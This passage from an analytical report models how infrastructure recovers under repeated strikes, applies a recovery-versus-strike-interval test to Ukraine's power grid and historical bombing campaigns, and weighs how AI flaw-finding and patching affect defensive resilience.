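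The researchers fitted the equations to five regions and simulated random hurricanes over ten years, 500 times for each region. Every region had one stable state with high social capacity and few outages, and another with no social capacity. San Juan, the capital's region, lasted longest before collapse. Humacao, the smallest of the five, rarely lasted more than 1,000 days. In all five regions, collapse came later when people could repair services more efficiently or depended on them less. Yabe and colleagues also cite an earlier model in which a series of small shocks could push a system into the bad state.

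The data come from one recovery and contain no collapse, so the bad state is inferred only from the equations. Water was the only service with regional data. The study is good evidence that repair and social recovery affect each other, but weak evidence about how many hurricanes, or attacks, a region could survive.

A more abstract model shows how sharp the boundary between recovery and collapse can be. In *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2018) linked two networks, which could represent a power grid and the telecommunications system that controls it. Each node in one network needs a partner in the other. The simulation runs in rounds:

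1. Some nodes in the first network fail, and any node cut off from the main working part of that network fails too.
2. Their partners in the second network fail, which cuts off more nodes there.
3. Crews try to repair pairs of failed nodes that both lie next to the working parts of their networks. Each such pair has a fixed chance of repair.
4. The remaining damage spreads back to the first network, and the next round begins.

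The networks always either recovered fully or collapsed fully. They survived light damage even without repair, and collapsed after very heavy damage regardless of repair. In between, they recovered only if the chance of repair was above a critical value. In one version, each node had five links and each eligible pair had a 50 percent chance of repair per round. The networks collapsed if 39.1 percent of the first network's nodes survived the initial damage, but recovered fully if 39.2 percent did.

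Real infrastructure would probably fail less abruptly than the model does. In the model, every node depends completely on its partner, while a real substation may have batteries or staff who can operate it by hand. Earlier research that Di Muro and colleagues cite found that networks that depend less on each other decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. The model covers only a single shock, but it suggests that a second strike could turn recovery into collapse with very little damage if it arrived while repairs were only slightly outpacing failures.

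### Slower recovery as a warning

Systems close to such a boundary often recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. *Resilience* illustrates it with a small lake with seasonal droughts. The lake recovers when the rain returns, but if each recovery takes longer than the last, the next drought may arrive before the lake is back to normal. Recovery slows because the processes that restore the system are only slightly stronger than those that damage it. The linked networks showed this only in part. Recovery took more rounds when the chance of repair was lower, but heavier initial damage made little difference to how long full recovery took.

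Defenders could look for critical slowing down by comparing how long similar repairs take during a campaign. In the town, the average repair lengthens from 4.4 weeks to 6.7 as strikes go from monthly to weekly, a visible change that comes before total loss. But longer repairs don't always mean collapse is near. Strikes may have become more severe, or jobs may be waiting longer because crews are limited. An analyst would need to compare strikes of similar severity and separate waiting time from working time.

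Recovery times don't always lengthen before reserves run out. The company with three spare transformers completes three repairs in four weeks each and then needs 84 weeks for the fourth, a delay that can't be predicted from its earlier repair times. Counting the remaining spares would have given it months of notice. Emergency funds, clean backups and trained staff can also run down while recovery times stay the same.

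### Harm that nobody can repair

Faster repair shortens the time a system spends damaged, but it does little against a strike that destroys an intact system. *A Generalized Framework for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering* (Nardin, Marelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. In its model, a building is undamaged, damaged or collapsed. Earthquakes move the building towards collapse and repairs return it from damaged to undamaged, each at a fixed average rate, but a collapsed building cannot be repaired.

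They applied the model to a three-story steel frame exposed to the earthquake risk of L'Aquila in central Italy. Cutting the median repair time from 365 days to 30 reduced the share of time a surviving frame spent damaged over 50 years from about 6.9 percent to 0.6 percent. The chance of collapse over the same period fell only from 19 percent to 18 percent.

The reason is clear from a simplified formula for the collapse rate:

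collapse rate = (1 − f) × rate from undamaged + f × rate from damaged

Here f is the share of time the building spends damaged. Faster repair lowers f, but the frame was undamaged more than 90 percent of the time even with slow repairs, so most collapses happened to an undamaged building. Engineers need a stronger building to prevent those collapses. A version of the frame on sliding bearings, which isolate it from the shaking, had a collapse risk of about 2 percent over 50 years, whether repair was fast or slow. That figure is only illustrative, because the researchers used judgment to estimate the bearings' benefit. The 19 percent isn't typical either, because engineers had designed the original frame for laboratory tests.

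Damaging earthquakes are usually much further apart than the time repairs take, and the model leaves out aftershocks. Fast repair would prevent more collapses under frequent attack than it does in this model. Suppose that a site spends half its time damaged and that an attacker destroys damaged sites at five times the rate of undamaged ones. The site's collapse rate is then three times that of a site that is never damaged. If faster repair halves the time spent damaged, the collapse rate falls by a third. But even instant repair could not bring it below the rate for an undamaged site.

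If nothing can restore a function, its recovery time is infinite, and so is the tempo ratio, however long the strike interval. One strike is then enough to fail the test if it takes the function below its minimum. Smaller permanent losses add up. If each strike permanently removed 10 percent of the town's original supply, ten strikes would eliminate it, whether they came weekly or once a decade.

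For irreversible harm, the useful measure is the chance that at least one strike succeeds. If irreversible strikes occur at random, once a century on average, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. Halving the rate reduces that chance to 22 percent, but faster recovery doesn't change it.

Few infrastructure losses are irreversible in this sense. The owner of a collapsed building can move the work elsewhere and build a replacement, so the recovery time is long but finite. Deaths and exposed secrets are irreversible because neither life nor secrecy can be restored. An analyst therefore has to decide which function matters before calling a loss permanent.

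### Learning between strikes

An attack can also make the next one less likely to succeed. After a strike, defenders know how the attacker got in, and voters and managers are more willing to pay for protection. If the defenders close that route and rebuild the system with fewer weak points, the attacker needs more attempts to succeed again, and the strike interval grows. *Resilience* goes further, arguing that transforming a system after a breakdown is more promising than trying to rebuild it as it was.

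Rebuilding stronger may take longer, but it can still lower the tempo ratio. A hospital that recovers in four weeks and suffers a strike every eight has a ratio of 0.5. If it spends six weeks on each recovery but strikes then come only every 16 weeks, the ratio falls to about 0.38. The ratio falls whenever the interval between strikes grows by a larger percentage than the recovery time. A town whose repairs become 10 percent slower after every strike can hold its ratio steady if each rebuilding also makes the next interval 10 percent longer.

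Evidence from natural disasters suggests that people learn best under moderate pressure. According to research that Buijs and colleagues review, manageable floods encourage better policy, while extreme or constant flooding stalls it because the response uses up the money and staff that improvements need. The benefits are clearest when the next event is of the same type and no more intense than the last. For example, floodplain communities adapt to frequent small floods but remain vulnerable to rare large ones.

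This is less encouraging for defenders than it may seem, because an attacker can switch methods to get around a new defence, unlike a river when a town builds a flood wall. Iran had more than two years to protect its petrol stations after the first operation against them, but the second disabled almost as large a share.

Learning also takes time. If a hospital needs six months to redesign its network and strikes come every month, it will suffer about five more strikes before the new design protects it. Each strike can delay the redesign by pulling engineers away to restore the old network. Defenders can avoid some of this delay by keeping a separate team on the redesign, but that leaves fewer people for repairs.

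## The test applied to Ukraine's power grid

Russia's missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power grid show how recovery goes when an attacker keeps returning while crews are still at work, though they offer no evidence on how often AI agents could strike. Green Deal Ukraïna, an energy research project, counted 5,796 attacks on the grid by February 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*, or about four a day since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. At the height of the attacks in the winter of 2025–26, conventional power plants could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts (GW) against a peak load of about 18 GW. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

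The attacks continued into the next winter. The table gives the Ukrainian Energy Ministry's weekly counts of them, as reported by Outlook India, Report (*Russia carried out more than 100 strikes on Ukraine's oil and gas sector last week*, 2026) and Interfax-Ukraine (*Russia attacks energy, oil and gas sectors dozens of times*). The counts include attacks on oil and gas sites as well as on the power grid.

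| Week in November 2026 | Attacks | Incidents of damage | Incidents per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 128 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 9–15 | 116 | 161 | 1.4 |
| 16–22 | 100 | 224 | 2.2 |
| 23–29 | 79 | 212 | 2.7 |

Attacks fell by 38 percent over the month, but damage incidents hardly changed. Repair crews had about as many new jobs in the last week as in the first, though an analyst who counted only attacks would conclude that the pressure on them was easing. Neither count measures how serious the damage was.

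### Which function, and how much of it

The function is the electricity that reaches consumers. In Kyiv and other large cities it also includes heat, because the same plants produce both. The result of the test depends on where the minimum lies:

- If the minimum is a grid that holds together, Ukraine met it. Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann (2026), in *Lessons from last winter*, report that operators avoided a nationwide blackout.
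- If the minimum is enough power for everyone at the busiest hour, Ukraine fell well short. Peak demand in February 2026 was 16.4 GW, and generation and imports together supplied 12.3 GW, according to Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in February 2026* (2026). A quarter of the demand went unmet.
- If the minimum is 20 hours of power a day, the answer changed within a month. Outages averaged almost 12 hours a day across the surveyed regions on February 8 and under two hours by early March.

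### The strike interval

There were 816 damage incidents in the four weeks of November, or about one every 50 minutes somewhere in the country. No household experienced strikes at that rate, but the national rate matters because regions share resources. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, notes that companies have had to ration technical teams and materials across regions.

Regional figures are more useful. According to Outlook India, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in mid-November that the Dnipro region had taken 131 hits since the start of September and the Kyiv region 125. That is one hit every 14 or 15 hours in each region. A hit counts as a strike only if it cuts off consumers, and the grid may be able to route power around the damage. If one hit in ten cut off consumers, the strike interval in the Dnipro region would be about six days. Zelenskyy also said that Russian forces concentrated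 on a few regions for several days at a time, so crews there faced a much shorter interval during those days.

The interval between attacks is longer for a single plant, but the data are harder to interpret. UNN's *Nearly 50 missiles and drones attacked the capital's combined heat and power* (2026) reports yearly figures that Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, gave parliament for two of the city's combined heat and power plants, CHP-5 and CHP-6. Twelve missiles and drones hit them in 2022, seven in 2023, none in 2024 and 19 in 2025. By October 14, 2026, that year's figure for the capital's plants was nearly 50, or about one every six days. But Klitschko counted weapons, and several can arrive in one night. If they came five at a time, attacks occurred about once a month.

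### Recovery time by component

The energy expert Mykhailo Honchar told UNN's *Strikes on three combined heat and power plants* that crews can replace severed wires quickly but need a long time to replace a transformer. He would not give a general figure, because the time also depends on whether a spare exists and where it is. Published estimates cover a wide range:

| Work needed | Reported time | Source of the estimate |
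|---|---|---|
| Repairs to transmission equipment | Often hours or days | Stubbe and colleagues |
| Manufacture of lower-voltage equipment | Up to three months | Head of Ukrenergo, the state grid operator |
| Manufacture of 750-kilovolt equipment | Up to a year | Head of Ukrenergo |
| Repair of generating units in Kyiv | More than six months | Dates of damage and repair in 2026 |

The manufacturing times come from the Kyiv Independent's *Destroy. Fix. Repeat* (2025). They exclude delivery and installation, and are shorter than the waits of up to four years that other buyers face for large transformers.

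Crews can repair a substation in days only if they have the parts; without spares, the same repair can take up to a year. Ukraine transmits much of its power at 330 and 750 kilovolts, which few other countries use, so most foreign equipment doesn't fit. DTEK, a large private energy company, had to refuse two second-hand Swiss transformers worth $10 million each. By November 2025 Ukrenergo had used up nearly all the suitable second-hand stock. Two months later an appeal for foreign aid, *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026), said energy companies had no power transformers left in reserve. Ukraine has since begun to rebuild its reserves, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) still lists shortages of replacement equipment as a limit on repairs, Outlook India reports.

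Labour is also short. People interviewed for the Green Deal Ukraїna report estimated that critical infrastructure sites lacked 25 to 30 percent of the staff they needed. Air-raid alerts reduce the hours the remaining staff can work. The alerts sound around the clock and can last for hours, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), and crews return to work only after the all-clear.

These two shortages multiply. Suppose a fully staffed crew working around the clock would finish a job in ten days. If the crew is 25 percent short and alerts stop work for six hours a day, it has about 56 percent of the planned working hours, and the job takes 18 days. If strikes come every two weeks, the tempo ratio rises from 0.7 with the full crew and no interruptions to 1.3 with both shortages. The six hours are an assumption, since no source gives an average for time lost to alerts.

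Some attacks hit the repair work directly. In late November 2026, Russia attacked a site in the Rivne region again during emergency repairs, injuring an energy worker. According to Stubbe and colleagues, more than 300 energy workers have died since 2022.

### Kyiv's heat and power plants

Kyiv's three large plants have gone through a cycle of destruction, repair and renewed destruction. In January 2026, according to the embassy appeal, the city's plants had lost 572 megawatts of capacity. On August 7, city official Petro Panteleiev said Kyiv was restoring 450 megawatts of generating capacity, according to 24 Kanal's *Kyiv has prepared a gigawatt of heat generation and is restoring 450 MW of power units* (2026). On October 14, Russia struck all three plants.

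The plants were still under repair about 29 weeks after the January damage, and the October attack came after about 39 weeks. The tempo ratio for their electricity was therefore at least 0.7, and it reached 1 if engineers needed until October to finish. This assumes that no other strike set back the same units in between. Klitschko's count of nearly 50 missiles and drones makes that doubtful, and extra strikes would shorten the interval.

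The claim that the plants were "destroyed again" is about electricity, and it is partly guesswork. Klitschko said in October that the city's capacity to generate electricity had been destroyed despite the repairs. Olena Pavlenko, who heads DiXi Group, told AFP that she assumed most of the plants were "fully destroyed again", but added that the extent of the damage was not public. A member of parliament, Oleksii Kucherenko, said that the three plants had stopped making electricity but were starting up to supply heat, according to Typovyi Kyiv's *Kyiv's heat and power plants produce heat but not electricity after the attack*. Most of the homes that depend on the plants for heat still got it after the October attack, though parts of two districts had none when the heating season began.

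Losing the plants did not black out the city either. About 600,000 people lost power for a time, but Honchar explained that most of Kyiv's electricity comes over high-voltage lines from nuclear plants far to the west. The city used 1 to 1.2 GW in October and may need 1.8 to 2 GW in cold weather, so it now depends on those lines and the substations at the end of them.

### A moving target

Russia has changed its main targets several times. Green Deal Ukraïna's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* lists high-voltage substations in the first winter of the war, thermal and hydroelectric plants in the next two, and gas production, heat and power plants, and local substations in 2025–26. In October 2026 the head of Ukrenergo, Vitalii Zaichenko, said Russia had shifted from power plants and high-voltage substations to transmission lines.

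The shift makes past recovery times a poor guide to future ones. Repairing a power plant does little for a region that has lost the lines connecting it to the plant. On November 7, 2026, Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it consumed, yet Kyiv and other northern, eastern and central regions were seriously short of power because of damage to substations and networks. An analyst who tracked only generating capacity would have concluded that the country had recovered.

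Power lines are usually quicker to repair than turbines, so the shift toward attacking lines may have shortened the average repair. But Ukraine has far more lines than power plants, and air defences cannot cover all of them. The number of repairs can therefore rise enough to cancel the time saved on each one.

### Failing locally and in winter

In February 2026 the national grid had a tempo ratio of roughly 2 and still recovered. Outages took about three weeks to fall from nearly 12 hours a day to under two. The 32-day survey showed three major waves of attacks, about one every eleven days. Ukraine's crews could catch up at that ratio because they work in many places at once. Milder weather and the regions that the surveyors added during the month may also explain part of the improvement.

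Areas with few alternative supplies did much worse. Troieshchyna, a district of Kyiv with 260,000 inhabitants, depends on one high-voltage substation and on CHP-6. It cannot draw on its neighbours while crews repair either of them, so its recovery time is the full repair time. On the opposite bank of the Dnipro, small boiler houses kept more homes warm after attacks on the large plants. Eastern regions generally had longer outages than western ones, partly because grid bottlenecks stop imported power from reaching them. In November 2026, a large blackout in Odesa also cut off water and stopped electric transport, according to UNIAN (2026).

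Winter also makes the test harder, because people need more power and can't go without it for as long. Between December 2025 and May 2026, damage to heating systems left hundreds of thousands of people without heat and hot water for weeks at temperatures below minus 20°C, according to a UN human rights report summarised by Outlook India. When heating fails, people also plug in electric heaters, which adds load to a grid that is already short of power.

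DiXi Group's forecast for the winter of 2026–27 shows how much the result depends on the attacker and the weather. With moderate weather and no major new losses of generation, power would fall short in 8 percent of hours, by at most 2.57 GW, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. If attacks intensified, it would fall short in 68 percent of hours, by up to 5.67 GW, and three days at minus 20°C would raise the peak shortage to 6.67 GW. The mildest scenario leaves out damage to the substations that supply large cities, so it probably understates the outages there.

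### Imports, local supply and air defence

Imports replace lost power within hours and need no repairs in Ukraine. When regulators raised the cap on wholesale electricity prices in January 2026, average imports rose from 775 to more than 1,700 megawatts. The increase exceeded the total capacity Kyiv's plants had lost. But the connections to Europe can carry only 2,450 megawatts for Ukraine and Moldova together, and available generation that month was about 7,000 megawatts short of demand.

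Decentralised supply reduces the loss from each strike. The water utility in Mykolaiv kept its pumps running on solar panels and batteries through a 12-hour blackout on January 14, 2026. But Ukraine has been slow to add such supply. The government wanted 1.5 GW of new distributed generation by the end of 2026, according to DiXi Group's *Summer Electricity Outlook 2026* (2026), but Ukraine had added only about 400 MW of small gas-fired units by November. The IEA found that connecting equipment often took months after delivery, and that few local generators could run when the wider grid was down. In Kyiv, workers had connected only five of the 12 generators meant for the water supply, according to UA.News' *Six backup heat sources are being built in Kyiv*. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, who used to run Ukrenergo and now heads a company that builds such systems, called the program "effectively a failure".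 He has a commercial interest in a larger program, but the delivery figures support him.

Air defence is a form of interdiction, because Russia has to replace every missile that an interceptor destroys. The Kyiv Independent calculated that Ukraine shot down 27 percent of missiles in the first 18 days of November 2025, so 73 percent got through. Raising the interception rate to about 64 percent would halve the number getting through and double the strike interval, assuming Russia didn't fire more. Halving every repair time would lower the tempo ratio by the same amount, but engineers can't double the speed at which a factory makes transformers.

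Stubbe and colleagues put air defence first among their ten recommendations because everyone they consulted called it the top priority, although they say it is outside their expertise. They also recommend long-range weapons to destroy Russian missile factories and launch sites. But interception rates have declined as Russia has introduced faster, jet-powered drones, according to the IEA, and Zelenskyy has complained of shortages of Patriot missiles. The grid survived the winter of 2025–26 with both partial air defence and rapid repair, so its survival doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

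### The missing repair records

Nobody outside the Ukrainian authorities can calculate a firm tempo ratio for the grid, mainly because there is no public record of completed repairs. The ministry publishes weekly counts of attacks and damage, but without a matching count of repairs, an analyst can't tell whether the backlog is growing.

None of the partial figures measures what the test requires. UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026) reports that DTEK restored power to nearly eight million households in Kyiv and four regions in November 2026. That count doesn't show how long the households had waited, and it may include the same household several times. EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, reports that Ukraine restored roughly 5 GW of more than 25 GW of lost generating capacity in two years. At that pace the remaining 20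 GW would take eight years, but some of the lost capacity is in plants under Russian occupation, which repair crews can't reach. The government's figure of 6 GW is its goal for restoration before the 2026–27 heating season, so it doesn't measure completed repairs.

The embassy appeal gives a peak demand of 18 GW, domestic generation of 6.4 GW and a deficit of 5.2 GW, basic figures that do not add up even with imports. *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych, 2025) relies largely on news and social media because the authorities restrict official data, and it could not establish the condition of generators, lines or transformers.

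The secrecy is justified because a public list of finished repairs would show Russia when to strike next. A defender could keep the necessary record privately, noting for each site the date of the hit, the service lost, the dates of partial and full restoration, the hours lost to alerts and the spares used.

### Leuna and the Korean railways

Two older bombing campaigns have fuller records, one of a target that never recovered and one of a target that mostly did. In May 1944 Allied bombers began to attack the Leuna works, Germany's largest synthetic fuel plant. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later counted 22 attacks in about eleven months, or one every 15 days. The first attack stopped production, and repair crews had part of the plant running again ten days later. After the second, the plant took more than five weeks to return to 75 percent of capacity. The tempo ratio was therefore below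 1 for restoring partial production and above 2 for restoring 75 percent of capacity. From the first attack until the end of the war, Leuna averaged 9 percent of capacity.

The survey's figures also suggest that the damage compounded. Leuna reached 75 percent in early July after almost six weeks without an attack. In the autumn it had about as long to recover, with one interruption from what the survey called a small raid, but reached only 28 percent. By January it was producing 15 percent. This result took great effort from the attackers, who flew 6,552 bomber sorties against this one plant.

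Repair crews did better in Korea. From August 1951, American aircraft tried to cut North Korea's railways faster than crews could repair them. Crews along the lines filled craters and relaid track, often within a day, using materials stored nearby. By late December, according to Robert Futrell's history *The United States Air Force in Korea*, air force intelligence officers conceded that the repairs had broken the rail blockade of the capital, Pyongyang. The railways also didn't need to run at full capacity to supply the front, because it had stopped moving and a Chinese division used roughly a tenth of the supplies of an American one.

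Ukraine's grid contains both easily repaired targets and ones that are hard to replace. Severed wires resemble Korean track, which ordinary crews could replace from local stocks, while turbines and 750-kilovolt transformers are closer to the machinery at Leuna. Even easily repaired targets can stay out of service, though, if attacks are concentrated. In March 1952 the Americans began bombing short stretches of Korean track day and night, and could close one for several days, but they did not have enough aircraft to keep many closed at once.

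## What defenders can change before relying on interdiction

A tempo ratio above 1 reflects how well defenders have prepared so far, and they can often improve on that without stopping the attacker. Where repair crews are plentiful and the losses from separate strikes add up, the average loss is the product of four numbers:

mean loss = attempts per week × share that succeed × loss per strike × weeks to recover

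The first two numbers together give the strike rate. The attacker decides how many attempts to make, but defenders can lower the other three numbers. They can also replace part of the lost service from another source.

Suppose the attacker in the town makes ten attempts a week, one of which succeeds and cuts the supply by 10 percent for four weeks. The mean loss is 40 percent. The town can reduce this to 20 percent by halving the share of attempts that succeed, the loss per strike, or the recovery time, or by finding a substitute for half of the missing supply. If it does all four, the mean loss falls to 2.5 percent. The tempo ratio falls only from 4 to 1, because it leaves out the size of the loss from each strike.

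### Four measures and their floors

*Hardening* lowers the share of attempts that succeed. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the early internet as an example. Self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage. The industry responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, better patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without anyone having to restrict access to computers.

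Hardening can't bring the success rate of attacks to zero, because new code brings new flaws and attackers can trick people who have legitimate access. If hardening halves the success rate, an attacker can also make up for it by trying twice as often, which AI makes easy.

*Dividing a system* lowers the loss per strike, as Kyiv's small boiler houses did when attacks disabled the large plants. How far the loss falls depends on what the separate parts still share. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at thousands of unconnected organisations because they all ran the same software. RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) uses the incident in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* to show how one firm's error can spread through its customers. An attacker who finds a flaw in shared software could cause such a crash on purpose, and a hundred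 small sites would then be no safer than one large one.

Spares, rehearsal and automation shorten recovery, as the materials kept beside North Korea's railways did. But recovery still takes at least as long as the steps that nobody can skip or speed up. If a ten-day recovery includes three days of safety inspections, no stock of spares will bring it below three days.

*Substitutes* keep the function going while the equipment is down, as manual work did for most of Maersk's cargo. A full substitute shortens recovery to the time needed to switch over, while a partial one reduces the loss from each strike. The floor depends on how much the substitute can carry and for how long, and an attacker may be able to strike it too.

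Substitutes also disappear if nobody maintains them. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep the ability to run their systems manually or with older technology, although this costs money. If a company redesigns a system so that it can't work without AI, staff will have nothing to fall back on when the AI fails.

### What AI can find and fix

AI could improve hardening by finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them. The largest public test was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven AI systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for using AI models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software totalling 54 million lines of code.

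Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). One passage there gives the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems patched 25 percent. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task.

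Defenders should not expect the same success rate on their own software. A flaw counted as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a defender with one system might find fewer. Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy. In *SoK*, an analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried standard tools on the same flaws. A fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63. A general-purpose coding agent patched 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw.

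The systems did less well on flaws nobody had planted, discovering 18 and patching 11. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were in Java software and that the systems patched none of the six flaws in C, a language common in operating systems and industrial equipment.

Reliability mattered as much as skill. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built most of its lead by continuing to run. The scoring also tolerated more errors than a hospital could accept in its patches, since a team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6 percent of its points on a task.

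In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent that searches software for flaws, had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers. Google's threat analysts had already seen signs that attackers were preparing to use the flaw. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. The case suggests that AI can prevent attacks, but it is one company's account, and the agent had a warning from analysts about where to look.

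### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects users only after someone has checked it and they have installed it. Patches that pass automated tests can still be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers manually check the patches written by the coding agent and a second AI agent. The agents correctly fixed 33 and 31 of the planted flaws, and the checking took two person-weeks. The AI contestants had needed less than an hour, on average, to submit a patch.

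Newer models have made this shortage of human reviewers worse. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies look for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. By May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity, according to Techzine. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed about 91 percent. But software maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them. Each took about two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

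Five months into the project, maintainers had fixed 202 findings, or 0.8 percent of the total, according to the security company VulnCheck. Only about a tenth of the findings had reached the maintainers, who had fixed about 8 percent of those, so the overall figure understates their speed. Most of the other findings were still waiting for someone to validate or report them. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) he criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its claims.

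The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the company HackerOne each closed a program that rewarded people for reporting flaws. They did so because the backlog had grown too large.

Installing a patch usually takes even longer than writing it. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025, so they predate Mythos.

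The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for the study. In these records, one flaw on one machine counts as one instance. Its researcher Saeed Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports how many instances were still open four weeks after a flaw joined the government list:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of listed flaws | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
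| Still open after four weeks | 27% | 35% |
| Patched before the flaw joined the list | 16.6% | 12.1% |

Organisations closed more instances in 2025 than ever before, and the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. (Verizon's median of 43 days is longer, probably because it counts a flaw as fixed only once every affected machine has the patch.) But like the overloaded repair crews, organisations are falling further behind, because the number of instances has grown almost eightfold in four years. The number still open after four weeks has risen from 31 million to 184 million.

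Verizon's analysts suggest that patching may have reached a "speed of light", a limit on how fast it can go while people sort, approve and schedule the work. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated patching. Qualys sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its figures suggest that hiring more staff will not be enough.

These delays limit how much AI can help by writing patches faster. Suppose a maintainer takes two weeks to fix a flaw and users take 43 days to install the fix. If an AI system wrote a correct patch in under an hour, the total would fall from 57 days to about 43, only a quarter less. Attackers can use the flaw during that time, and in 2023 the first known attack came an average of five days after a fix. The usual rules for disclosing flaws allow for slow installation. Anthropic, for example, waits about 45 days after a patch is available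 before it publishes the details of a flaw.

Automated installation could shorten the 43 days, but it has risks. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached customers automatically, and many would have caught the error if they had been able to test the update on a few machines first. A power company has even more reason to test, because a bad patch could cause the outage the company wants to prevent.

### The case for relying on resilience

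Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience mainly because it works wherever the attack comes from. Patches and backup power, for example, help even when a government does not know which model an attacker is using. Limiting the spread of dangerous models, by contrast, depends on a single barrier, which fails as soon as someone outside it builds or releases a comparable model. They point out that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To preserve the barrier, governments would need ever stronger powers over what companies may release and researchers may publish.

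They also argue that defenders have coped with a similar change before. Fuzzers and other automated tools, which anyone can download, have long found flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Defenders came out ahead because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. This is good evidence about the search for flaws, but weaker evidence about AI agents, which can also break in, move through a network and prepare the next attack.

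Jackson reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He expects AI accidents and misuse to become a normal part of life, and argues that countries able to limit the harm will gain more from AI in the long run, even if others develop it first. Most of the measures he recommends don't depend on knowing who or what caused an incident. A hospital with a tested backup system can switch to it whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign government or a malfunctioning AI agent. Many of the measures would also be useful without an AI threat. For example, better preparation for an AI-assisted biological attack also helps against natural epidemics.

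These arguments support resilience over controls on AI models, but they don't show that resilience is sufficient. They also don't settle whether governments could shut down particular campaigns, and neither does Bahrami and colleagues' case for resilience by design. Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios and writes that he is not arguing against prevention. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also doubt that the US government, as it now works, can organise the investment that resilience needs.

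### Highly capable attackers and the cost of defence

Hardening depends on designers anticipating what an attacker can do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, predicts that AI systems will begin improving themselves within two to ten years. It argues that the resulting systems would be capable enough to overturn any assumption about what AI can't do. A barrier that stops nine attempts in ten today might then stop almost none.

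That forecast is disputed and doesn't justify giving up on hardening now, but it does mean that success rates measured against today's models will go out of date. Human attackers have already overcome some barriers. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in an Iranian plant that was not connected to the internet.

Substitutes and divided systems should hold up better because they don't require defenders to predict the method of attack. A clinic with its own generator still has light no matter how the attacker disabled the grid. The exception is an attacker able to hit thousands of separate sites at once.

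Cost is a more immediate problem, since an attacker can choose among many targets and defenders must pay to protect them all. Suppose a country hardens 80 of its 100 hospitals, and an attacker that doesn't care which hospital it hits moves all its strikes to the other 20. The country suffers as many strikes as before, and each unprotected hospital suffers five times as many.

Individual organisations also have weak incentives to spend on resilience. Jackson notes that firms may hesitate to invest in protection if an incident can still reach them through a less careful partner. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that each organisation tends to spend too little on resilience because the benefits are spread so widely. Governments can correct this with subsidies or rules, but both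 take time.

The tempo test can reduce what defenders spend, because each function only has to stay above its minimum. A government could start with the functions that have the least slack, such as power in a district that depends on a single substation, and accept longer outages for services that people can do without for a month.

### Recalculating with achievable improvements

Before concluding that resilience has failed, an analyst should recalculate the result with the best defences that could be working when the threat arrives. Today's values make resilience look too weak if defenders still have time to improve. Ideal values make it look too strong, because they count backup systems that nobody has bought and rehearsals that nobody has held. The calculation has five steps:

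1. Estimate when capable attackers will have the ability in question. If the best AI models already have it, the gap between closed and open-weight models suggests that anyone could have it within about four to seven months.
2. Estimate how often attackers will make attempts at that date, and how many would succeed against today's defences.
3. List the improvements that defenders can finish and test by then, counting only those with money and staff.
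4. Put the improved values into the calculation and check that none is below its floor.
5. Compare the result with the minimum function, using a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each uncertain number.

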